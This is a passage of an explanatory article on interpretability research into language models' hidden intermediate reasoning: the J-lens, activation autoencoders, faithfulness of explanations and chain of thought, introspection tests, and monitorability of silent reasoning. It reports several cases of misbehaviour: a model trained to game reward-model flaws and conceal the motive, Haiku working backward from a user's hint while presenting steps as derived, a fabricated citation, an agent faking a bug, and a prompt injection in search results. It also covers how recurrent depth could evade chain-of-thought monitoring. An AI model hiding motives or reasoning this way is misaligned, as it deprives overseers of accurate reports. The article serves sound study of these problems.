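The researchers tested 50 two-step questions like the one about Dallas. In each, they left the answer alone and replaced the intermediate concept with another from the same category. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

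The swap might have worked only because the "spider" vector contained a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6", so that exchanging them changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it works out the answer.

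They then repeated the split into two components on 90 questions, finding the intermediate concepts by averaging the model's activity over other prompts that implied them. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, or 6% when they clamped the J-space. A swap counted as a success only if the new answer became the model's top choice, and that answer was a different word from the concept. This makes the results stronger evidence that the J-space carries steps the model uses than the results from swapping reports. The remainder also contains usable information about the concept, since swapping it sometimes changed the answer, but later layers mostly have to bring that information into the J-space before it can affect the answer.

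Some examples extend earlier findings from attribution graphs. For a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night", at the start of the second line the readout contained "fight". Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The planned rhyme had therefore influenced the word before it, which meets Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition for a plan. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

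The model can also use one representation for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 swaps of number words did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them differently from number words.

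### The steps of a longer sum

Numbers that the model has computed behave differently. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the values 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the readout in that order. The 21 reaches it about 71% of the way through the model, the 42 at about 79%, and the 49 only in the final layers. To test where each value affected the answer, Gurnee and colleagues altered it at one layer at a time, using differences between average activity on other sums. Altering a value changed the answer only around the depth where the J-lens had shown it.

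They tested the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5 by swapping J-lens coordinates.

| Swap | Answer if the model uses the new value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "Doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| Final 7 → another number | Changes with the number | More likely, but not the top answer |
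| 4 or 17 → another number | Changes with the number | Almost no effect |

The first two rows are especially convincing because the same number, 63, leads to different answers depending on which step it replaces, so the model must be carrying out the remaining operations on it. The "doubled" result suggests that the model combines "times" and "2" into a single operation before applying it to 21.

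The last row suggests that the model adds 4 and 17 outside the J-space and that only the total enters it. This fits the earlier evidence that models add using positions on circles and lookup features for pairs of final digits. The vocabulary has no words for these, so a readout of words would miss them. When the researchers drew an attribution graph for this sum with J-lens vectors as its nodes, most of the influence on the answer came from activity that the J-lens couldn't translate into words. The J-lens therefore shows the results of the silent steps but misses much of the arithmetic between them.

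Researchers can recover some of that arithmetic without any prompts by applying the J-lens to a feature's weights. They examined an addition feature, of the kind traced in Haiku, that is active when a sum ends in 95. Its input weights respond to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are near 95, and its output weights promote numbers ending in exactly 95. This matches the graph of 36 + 59, which also combines a last digit with a size estimate.

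### What a model can do without its J-space

If the J-space carries intermediate steps, removing it should damage reasoning more than it damages fluent writing. To test this, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a narrower or wider range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid just deleting its answers.

With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less, and it still wrote fluently. Its performance was essentially unchanged on multiple-choice questions, judgements of sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. On translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and a simple cipher, it performed well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5.

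Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a split between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. But performance on trivia questions also fell sharply, and many of those require only one remembered fact. The tasks that held up mostly involve choosing an option, giving a label or copying words from a passage, while those that got worse require the model to produce its own words. So ablation may also remove words the model was preparing to use later, since the researchers protected only the most likely next tokens.

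More targeted experiments avoid this problem by making a model use the same information in different ways. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activity while it read the question. The model said French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote in Spanish when it had to continue the passage. The results were similar for all eight passages.

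A test with numbers gave the same pattern. Given one passage, the model had to continue the text with line breaks in the right places, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that length written as a word. The researchers moved any count in the forties to the sixties. This changed the stated length from 46 to 65 and the letter from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were. The count didn't appear in the readout during the line-break task, although the model clearly had it in some form, because it broke the lines correctly.

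On school-level maths problems, ablating the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This suggests that written reasoning can partly replace the J-space by holding results that the model would otherwise have to keep internally.

Ablation also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. It had the same effect on the model's descriptions of how an imagined person feels while waiting for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general, so the change is weak evidence about whether the model has experiences.

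### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so a reader has to guess the rest. This is a serious problem for negation because "not an amphibian" has no token of its own. Even if both "not" and "amphibian" appeared in the readout, we couldn't tell whether the model had combined them or which concept "not" applied to.

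The researchers tried two extensions, the template lens and the oracle lens. The template lens averages a model's activity just before it would say a given word, which gives a vector for words of any length. With it, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. The oracle lens uses trained models to suggest a list of short phrases. For a user who had taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the list included "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!" Such phrases look more like thoughts than single words do, but a trained model supplied them.

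Some readouts make no sense even in the middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know why. They also haven't found the mechanism that determines which concepts enter the J-space. The lack of meaningful readouts in the early layers could mean that these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the J-lens can't read them.

### Turning activity into prose

Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a method that produces full descriptions. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers have learned a lot from attribution graphs and similar tools, but that the outputs of these tools are complex and still need interpreting. A natural language autoencoder is meant instead to produce an explanation anyone can read.

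It consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one internal vector in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the vector. If $h$ is the original vector, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

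The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the vectors. That is far more than the J-space explains, but the method is meant to describe everything in a vector, including what the model couldn't normally report.

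In one of the researchers' examples, Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. When the model answered, it attended to both results, but more strongly to its own.

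The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. For the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the text, passed both versions to the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This could be simply because having "mouse" in the edited text made the model more likely to write that word. Another test avoids this problem. Its prompt asked for an odd number but said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

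These interventions show that the explanations contain some information the model uses, but not that every sentence in them is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations often included false details, such as quotations that were not in the original text, and that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the text the model was reading, but there is no such record for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

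The verbalizer can also add information that the vector doesn't encode. Suppose a vector encodes only "an animal that spins webs". Because the verbalizer is a copy of a capable language model, it could infer "spider" and output that word, even if the original model hadn't yet made the inference. The J-lens multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix, so it can't make such inferences.

Even the readable style comes partly from the training procedure. Reconstruction alone doesn't reward clear prose, and some early runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and trained the verbalizer on these summaries before reinforcement learning. A penalty during reinforcement learning also helped keep the text readable, and the style of the summaries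 persisted.

Paraphrasing an explanation, translating it into French or shuffling its paragraphs hardly affected the reconstruction. This means the two copies weren't passing information through a hidden code, and that the vector does little to determine the wording or the order of the points. The verbalizer wrote the whole explanation from a single vector, so the sentences and their order could come entirely from the verbalizer, even if the explanation reads like a train of thought.

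## What models say about their computation compared with what is measured

When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95 from 36 + 59, it describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Its attribution graph for the calculation shows parallel paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, with no step for carrying.

### Why Haiku says it carried the 1

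Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the fact that Haiku learned to explain sums differently from how it learned to add them. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and people who explain 36 + 59 write about carrying. It learned to add because training strengthened the internal connections that made right answers more likely. Neither process involved checking the explanations against the connections. No textbook describes a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, so Haiku had no accurate description to imitate.

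Haiku may still be able to access the relevant activity when it explains its answer, because attention can read from the "=" sign, where the addition features were active. But a model can predict a typical explanation without reading that activity, so training put little pressure on Haiku to learn to read it.

How much a report $R$ tells us about a process $C$ depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}$$

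For carrying, this ratio is close to 1, since Haiku would probably describe carrying whether or not it had carried anything. The same problem arises if a model says it talks to itself before answering, because people have written a great deal about their inner speech and a model can imitate that too. A denial isn't much better as evidence if the model has learned in training how an AI assistant should describe itself.

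Sometimes a model's explanation matches the measured computation. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and had Haiku suggest one other symptom to ask about. Haiku answered "visual disturbances" and then wrote that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but the graph contained features for it. Suppressing them changed the answer to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. Haiku's explanation therefore named a concept it had used. But a doctor who saw only the question and the answer would probably have given the same explanation, so the match doesn't show that Haiku consulted its own activity.

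Statements such as "I can't answer that" are more clearly linked to the model's computation. Haiku normally declines to say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When the researchers activated features for known names and answers, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The refusal therefore depends on an internal signal of whether the name is familiar. This signal only roughly indicates what Haiku knows. In one case, Haiku recognised a researcher's name, wrongly guessed that it could name one of the researcher's papers, and made one up.

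Training can also more directly make a model's reports differ from its computation. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the automated judges that score a model's answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning them. The model did not reveal this motive when people asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 conversations they tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts when the conversation format was removed. One of the flaws was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%, so the model was using information that it did not disclose.

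### Written steps that match the computation, and steps that don't

A chain of thought could be more reliable than an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads each written step before it produces the next. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in which Haiku solved a maths problem step by step and found a different relationship between the text and the computation in each.

When the problem required the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote 0.8, and its graph contained features for the square root of 64, so the written step matched the calculation. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, which Haiku can't easily work out, it also wrote a value as if it had calculated it. But the graph contained no sign of a calculation, and Haiku seemed to be guessing.

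In the third example, the user said they had worked out the answer and got 4. One of the remaining steps was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that this value came from the user's 4. Haiku had worked backward from the 4 to find a cosine that would lead to it, then presented the steps in the usual order, as if the 4 had followed from the 0.8.

The third graph, from the hinted problem, is better evidence than the second because it shows a positive connection from the hint to the intermediate value. The second graph shows no calculation, which is weak evidence that none took place, since an attribution graph can miss one. In the hinted problem, Haiku also had to take the coming multiplication into account before it wrote 0.8, and its written reasoning conceals that step. Three chosen examples aren't enough to estimate how often any of this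 happens, but they do show that readers can't always tell from the text which kind of step they are looking at.

### Is the answer fixed before the chain begins?

If a model often settled on its answer before writing anything, its chain of thought would justify the answer rather than calculate it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Each prompt included three solved examples, and the model then wrote out a chain such as "B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6". All the values were single digits. The problems came in five levels, with up to three steps and sometimes an unneeded equation.

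The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every layer, token position and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No equation appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 is 5. The table gives the best accuracy of any probe before and during the chain in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Problem | Value | Before the chain (%) | During the chain (%) |
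|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B (given) | 100 | 100 |
| | A | 35.8 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 50.6 | 100 |
| | B | 22.6 | 100 |
| | A (the answer) | 18.1 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | C (not needed) | 43.7 | 23.7 |

Before the chain began, the probes could read values stated in the problem but not the final answer. On the two-step problem in the first example, the probes for five of the nine models had exactly the same accuracy for A, 17.8%, probably because they had learned only to guess the most common digit. The probes could partly read values that needed one calculation, with accuracies for B between 29% and 67%, so the models may have started some of the calculation while reading the problem.

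The researchers tested whether the answer depended on this early work by patching in activity from a problem with different numbers, one equation and one block of four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the problem statement had little effect on the final answer, while patching late parts of the chain often changed it to the other problem's answer. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the activity at "B = 5", not on the earlier "B = 2 + 3". The model therefore seems to have reused the result it had written instead of calculating it again.

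This design favours the chain in one respect, because Kudo and colleagues kept the written text fixed while patching. A model with altered activity at the problem statement could still use the original numbers in the chain. The experiment shows that the model relies on those numbers when they are present, but it doesn't test whether earlier activity determined the chain the model generated, a question that Kudo and colleagues set aside.

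The models could do some of this work without writing it out. When the solved examples gave only final answers, Qwen2.5-7B still got 77.8% of the two-step problems right, compared with nearly 100% when it wrote the steps. The best probe for A before the output also improved, from 17.9% to 40.8%, plausibly because the model calculates more in advance when the examples indicate that it won't write the steps. The ability to solve a problem without writing the steps is therefore no evidence that the model does so when it can write them.

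Llama3.2-3B sometimes wrote a wrong value for B although a probe had found the right one in the model's internal activity a few tokens earlier. In Kudo and colleagues' example, the correct value was 4 and the model wrote 0. The cause is unclear, but a wrong written step doesn't always mean that the model never had the right value.

The hint in the cosine problem gave the model an answer to aim for, while a problem like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" does not, so the two results are compatible. Kudo and colleagues also chose problems for which the steps are useful. They point out that researchers in another study could predict a model's answers before it wrote its reasoning, but on tasks such as judging sentences about sports, which a model may be able to do without written steps. Written reasoning is probably most faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer.

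### Asking a model about a thought that researchers put there

A model's report about its internal state is hard to check if nobody knows what the state is. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the lead author of the Haiku study, avoided this problem by creating the state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method, which adds a vector for a known concept, such as bread, to the model's activity. The researcher then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

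A model with a strong "bread" vector will tend to write about bread, and could then infer from its own text that something is wrong. Detection is therefore more convincing when it comes before the model has mentioned the concept. The news report *LLMs show a "highly unreliable" capacity to describe their own internal processes* says the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. When asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 succeeded 42% of the time. The effect disappeared when the concept was injected at too early or too late a layer. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own neural activations* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

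In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Some models answered no, but they were more likely to answer yes if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into their earlier activity. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its internal state. Lindsey concludes that models have some awareness of their internal states, but calls it "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

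Later studies found that models can detect more injections than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied the injection in its answers, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when the model was acting as a trained assistant, so the ability seems to come largely from training after pretraining. But part of that training may also hide the ability, since detection rose about sixfold when the researchers ablated directions associated with refusing requests.

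| Study | Condition | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Opus 4 and 4.1, best result with the standard question | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| *Latent Introspection* | Qwen 32B, plain prompt | 0.3% | Not given |
| | Prompt with accurate information about introspection in AI | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher than with the plain prompt |
| Macar and colleagues | Unmodified model | 10.8% | 0% |
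| | Refusal directions ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% |

These rates come from different models and scoring rules, so they can't be used to rank the models. The larger problem is deciding whether any of the detections count as introspection.

### What else could produce a "yes"

Adding a large vector to a model's activations has many effects at once, which may include making "yes" more likely after any question. Suppose the logit of "no" is normally 4 higher than that of "yes", and the injection adds 5 to "yes". The model will now answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought, but it will also answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is the capital of Germany.

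*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that such a shift entirely explained the model's apparent success on yes-or-no questions. *Introspection or entropy?* also compared the introspection question with unrelated factual ones and concluded that current open models don't meet its criteria for introspection.

Injecting a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely. If the injection also pushes the model towards "yes", the two effects together could produce "Yes, I detect a thought about bread" without any monitoring by the model. This explanation is consistent with the absence of false alarms, because control trials have no injection and therefore no push towards "yes".

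*Latent Introspection* provides some evidence that injections do more than push the model towards answering "yes". Its injections were in earlier text, so attention had to carry their effect forward to the answer. The researchers also measured how much the model's guesses revealed about which of nine concepts they had injected. With the informative prompt, this rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, and a push towards "yes" alone would give none. The guesses therefore contained some information about the concept, though they were often wrong.

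Even a model that detects a disturbance may not be detecting it as something internal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes that a test of introspection must be impossible to solve from the input alone, and that success must require a representation of the model's own state, beyond the representation it uses for the task. Models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activity from manipulation of the text, which is consistent with detecting anomalies in general. In another test, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of introspection, models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states, but classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

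Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than a third party could get with equal or less computation. They tested whether models could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. A high temperature tends to make text erratic, so a reader could also guess the temperature from the text. The models appeared to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one. Haiku's account of 36 + 59 would not meet it either, because anyone who learned addition at school could have written the same account.

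*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this work, repeats the main experiments on a wide range of models, and finds the results "fairly messy". It also examines a confound in the opposite direction, in which models deny having mental states because of how they have learned to describe themselves as AI. Shiller concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it. The most promising candidates for introspection are closed models that outsiders can't test directly, so Shiller thinks researchers with access should have to show that those models are different.

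A model's report can still depend on its internal state. When Anthropic's researchers swapped "soccer" for "rugby" in a model's J-space, the sport it reported changed. But a model can name the sport it has chosen without representing the fact that it has made a choice, because the chosen sport only has to affect the answer. A model could therefore have an internal monologue, in the sense of reportable words, without introspection as Singh and colleagues define it. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) adds that introspection is disputed even in people, and that some researchers consider it an elaborate illusion.

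### How much a model can do before it writes

If self-reports are unreliable, we can measure which problems a model solves when it isn't allowed to write any steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indicators of how hard a model's reasoning will be to monitor: this ability, and how well the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought.

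The study found that models with lower perplexity before further training are better at reasoning without written steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. The connection with silent reasoning is plausible because some tokens are hard to predict without an intermediate step, as with the number of legs on the animal that spins webs.

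Some architectural changes also improved silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A model that solves a problem silently may have used a chain of intermediate steps, a direct association or several rough rules in parallel, and only internal measurements can distinguish these.

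### Why looping layers allows longer silent chains

An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, and each step of a calculation has to finish before a later layer can use the result. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 only in its final layers, so it could run out of layers on a much longer expression.

Reading more text doesn't remove this limit. Attention gives a token access to earlier positions only at the same depth, so a result from layer 50 can't go back to layer 5. If the model writes the result down, the written token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, where the early layers can use it.

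Recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, offers another way back. The model runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token, feeding the output of the last layer in the block into the first. If $L_1$ layers come before the loop, $L_2$ are inside it and $L_3$ come after, then $r$ passes through the loop give an effective depth of

$$D = L_1 + rL_2 + L_3$$

Suppose a hypothetical model has 10 layers before its loop, 40 inside it and 10 after. Running the loop twice instead of once increases the model's depth from 60 layers to 100 without adding weights. If each step of a calculation took 10 layers, the maximum would rise from 6 steps to 10. Looping also makes the order of operations more flexible. If multiplication needs a layer early in the loop, that layer can use the second pass to multiply a sum that only became available near the end of the first.

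In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a technique that would make its forthcoming Astra model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes the technique as recurrent depth in part of the model. Recurrent depth can also make a model more efficient, which gives developers a commercial reason to use it.

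OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, but said the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, takes this to suggest that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Neuralese is reasoning in a model's internal activity, in a form that people can't reliably read. Several safety experts whom Kahn interviewed or quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the method and taking it further.

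Depth limits how many consecutive steps a model can take, but the model may need fewer layers for each step as it improves. It could then do more without writing it out, even at the same depth, which fits OpenAI's later finding about perplexity. Pachocki had also said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Looping would add to that difficulty, since a loop can pass on the whole residual stream from one round to the next instead of a single token from a fixed vocabulary. The residual stream can include quantities that have no word, such as positions on a circle.

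## Outside checks and the dispute over the term internal monologue

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found the J-space, the small part of Claude's activity that the Jacobian lens (J-lens) can express as unspoken words. It compared the J-space to the way some people "think in words" without saying them out loud. The Decoder reported the finding under a headline about Claude's "hidden inner monologue". The article itself more cautiously described an internal working memory and said the finding means "Not much, really" for the debate about consciousness.

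Axios wrote that Claude holds ideas "without putting them into words", which sounds like the opposite of a monologue. Both descriptions have some basis, because Claude doesn't write these ideas down, but each J-lens pattern corresponds to a token in its vocabulary.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude models reproduce the architecture of a human mind, and they leave open how the unspoken words combine. The headline's term "monologue" would be accurate only if those words formed statements that follow one another, which the researchers consider unresolved.

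### Nanda's replication on an open model

Anthropic gave outside experts an early draft and published the commentaries that Dehaene and colleagues wrote in response. Neel Nanda's commentary includes a replication he did with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They built their own J-lens from 25 prompts, while Anthropic used 1,000.

| Test | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
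|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Questions in several languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping concepts |
| Words with typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
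| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions is ambiguous because related words like "France" and "Paris" may share a general "Frenchness" direction. If they do, swapping "France" for another country also partly swaps "Paris", and the answer can change even if the model never used France as a step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. The Qwen test showed no such difference. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy for the test to separate the two effects.

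The failure on arithmetic matters more for the idea of a monologue, because the best example of silent steps in order is Claude's sequence of 21, 42 and 49 when it computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Nanda thinks an experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failure. The lens would also miss 21 and 42 in any model that splits numbers into single digits. But until someone reproduces the sequence in an open model, the evidence for it comes only from experiments that outsiders can't repeat.

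Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have a "cognitive space" where they store intermediate values, and that the J-lens finds it better than the logit lens does. He takes no strong position on whether this space resembles a global workspace, the shared channel that some neuroscientists think makes information conscious.

Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations of a model's strange behaviour. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude read search results containing hidden instructions meant to manipulate it, and the readout included "fake" and "injection". Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of that explanation on a first reading. He considers the lens less useful for confirming an explanation, because he expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives. Those faults would also prevent the readout from serving as a transcript of what a model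 is thinking.

The replication also produced a new finding about some Chinese phrases that are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the readout after ambiguous text, such as a line that could be prose or verse, and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers steered it away from the Chinese phrases, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead.

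This looks like a silent question followed by an answer, which is closer to inner speech than a word like "spider" is. However, the researchers picked the examples by hand, and ablating the phrases had little effect. The phrases also appeared after gibberish, so they may only indicate confusion. Each phrase is also a single token in the vocabulary, so its grammar doesn't show that the model assembled a sentence.

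### Later tests of the lens

Others have since reproduced parts of the work in smaller models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" is the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, followed by "legs" and "claws". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The article reproduces the readout but not the swap with "ant", so it doesn't show that Gemma used the concept.

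*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) includes an intervention on Minerva-7B. Editing the model's activity along the chosen J-lens direction produced 11 corrections, while a random direction and the direction for an unrelated word produced none. The evidence that the J-lens reads the model better than the logit lens is weaker. In the middle layers, four prompts succeeded only with the J-lens and none only with the logit lens. If each method were equally likely to win such a case, the probability of a split this one-sided would be

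$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

which is too high to rule out chance. So Minerva supports the claim that these directions affect what a model says, but not yet the claim that the new lens is needed to find them.

### Why people call it a monologue

The J-space has several properties that we associate with talking to oneself. Its contents correspond to words, and the model can report them. In Claude's longer sums, they appear in the order the calculation uses them, and changing one of them changes the result.

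Some words in the readout also read like remarks about what the model is doing. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readout included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When Claude played another character, the readout included "fictional". When the researchers had it begin an answer that went against its preferences, the readout included "BUT", and Claude continued without voicing an objection.

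A training experiment supports the link between what a model could say and what it does. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct. They tested it without interruption, on transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and now had to summarise its progress. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25.

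The training therefore changed Haiku's behaviour largely through words that Haiku never wrote. Nanda likes the experiment but points out that several other theories could have motivated it. The experiment also shows only that words such as "honest" became active and had an effect, which is compatible with a loose collection of concepts.

### Are the contents really words?

The J-lens has one direction for each token, so it can only return tokens. It would produce a list of words even if the model represented its thoughts as pictures. Getting words from the lens is therefore not evidence that the model thinks in words.

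Gurnee and colleagues can reply that they used words only to find the patterns, and discovered separately that the patterns play a role in reasoning. This reply is good but incomplete. Nanda notes that in the arithmetic experiment, vectors made without the J-lens, from differences in average activity, affected the answer at the same depths. So the model does use these states, but a state found with the word "spider" could be a concept of a spider that is strongly connected to the word, rather than the word itself.

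There is some evidence for this second possibility. Swapping "France" for "China" changes Claude's answers about capitals and continents, so the pattern carries more than a word's spelling or sound. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that J-spaces in language models have approximately the same geometry as representations in vision models, up to a rotation, and extends the result to video models. A rotation $R$ preserves distances:

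$$\|Ru - Rv\| = \|u - v\|$$

So if "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "bridge" in one model, it stays closer after the rotation. A match with models of images and video suggests that the J-space reflects how things in the world resemble one another. The match doesn't rule out verbal thought, since word meanings reflect the same resemblances, but "concepts linked to words" is a safer description than "words".

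The limit to single tokens also makes longer concepts harder to identify. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) used 2,400 prompts to test whether the first token of a longer concept appears among the lens's top ten words. It treats a success as only a clue to the whole concept. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the readouts contain both tokens the model is about to produce and concepts important to the text. Some of what looks like inner wording may therefore be the next few words of the output.

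### A list of concepts and a sentence

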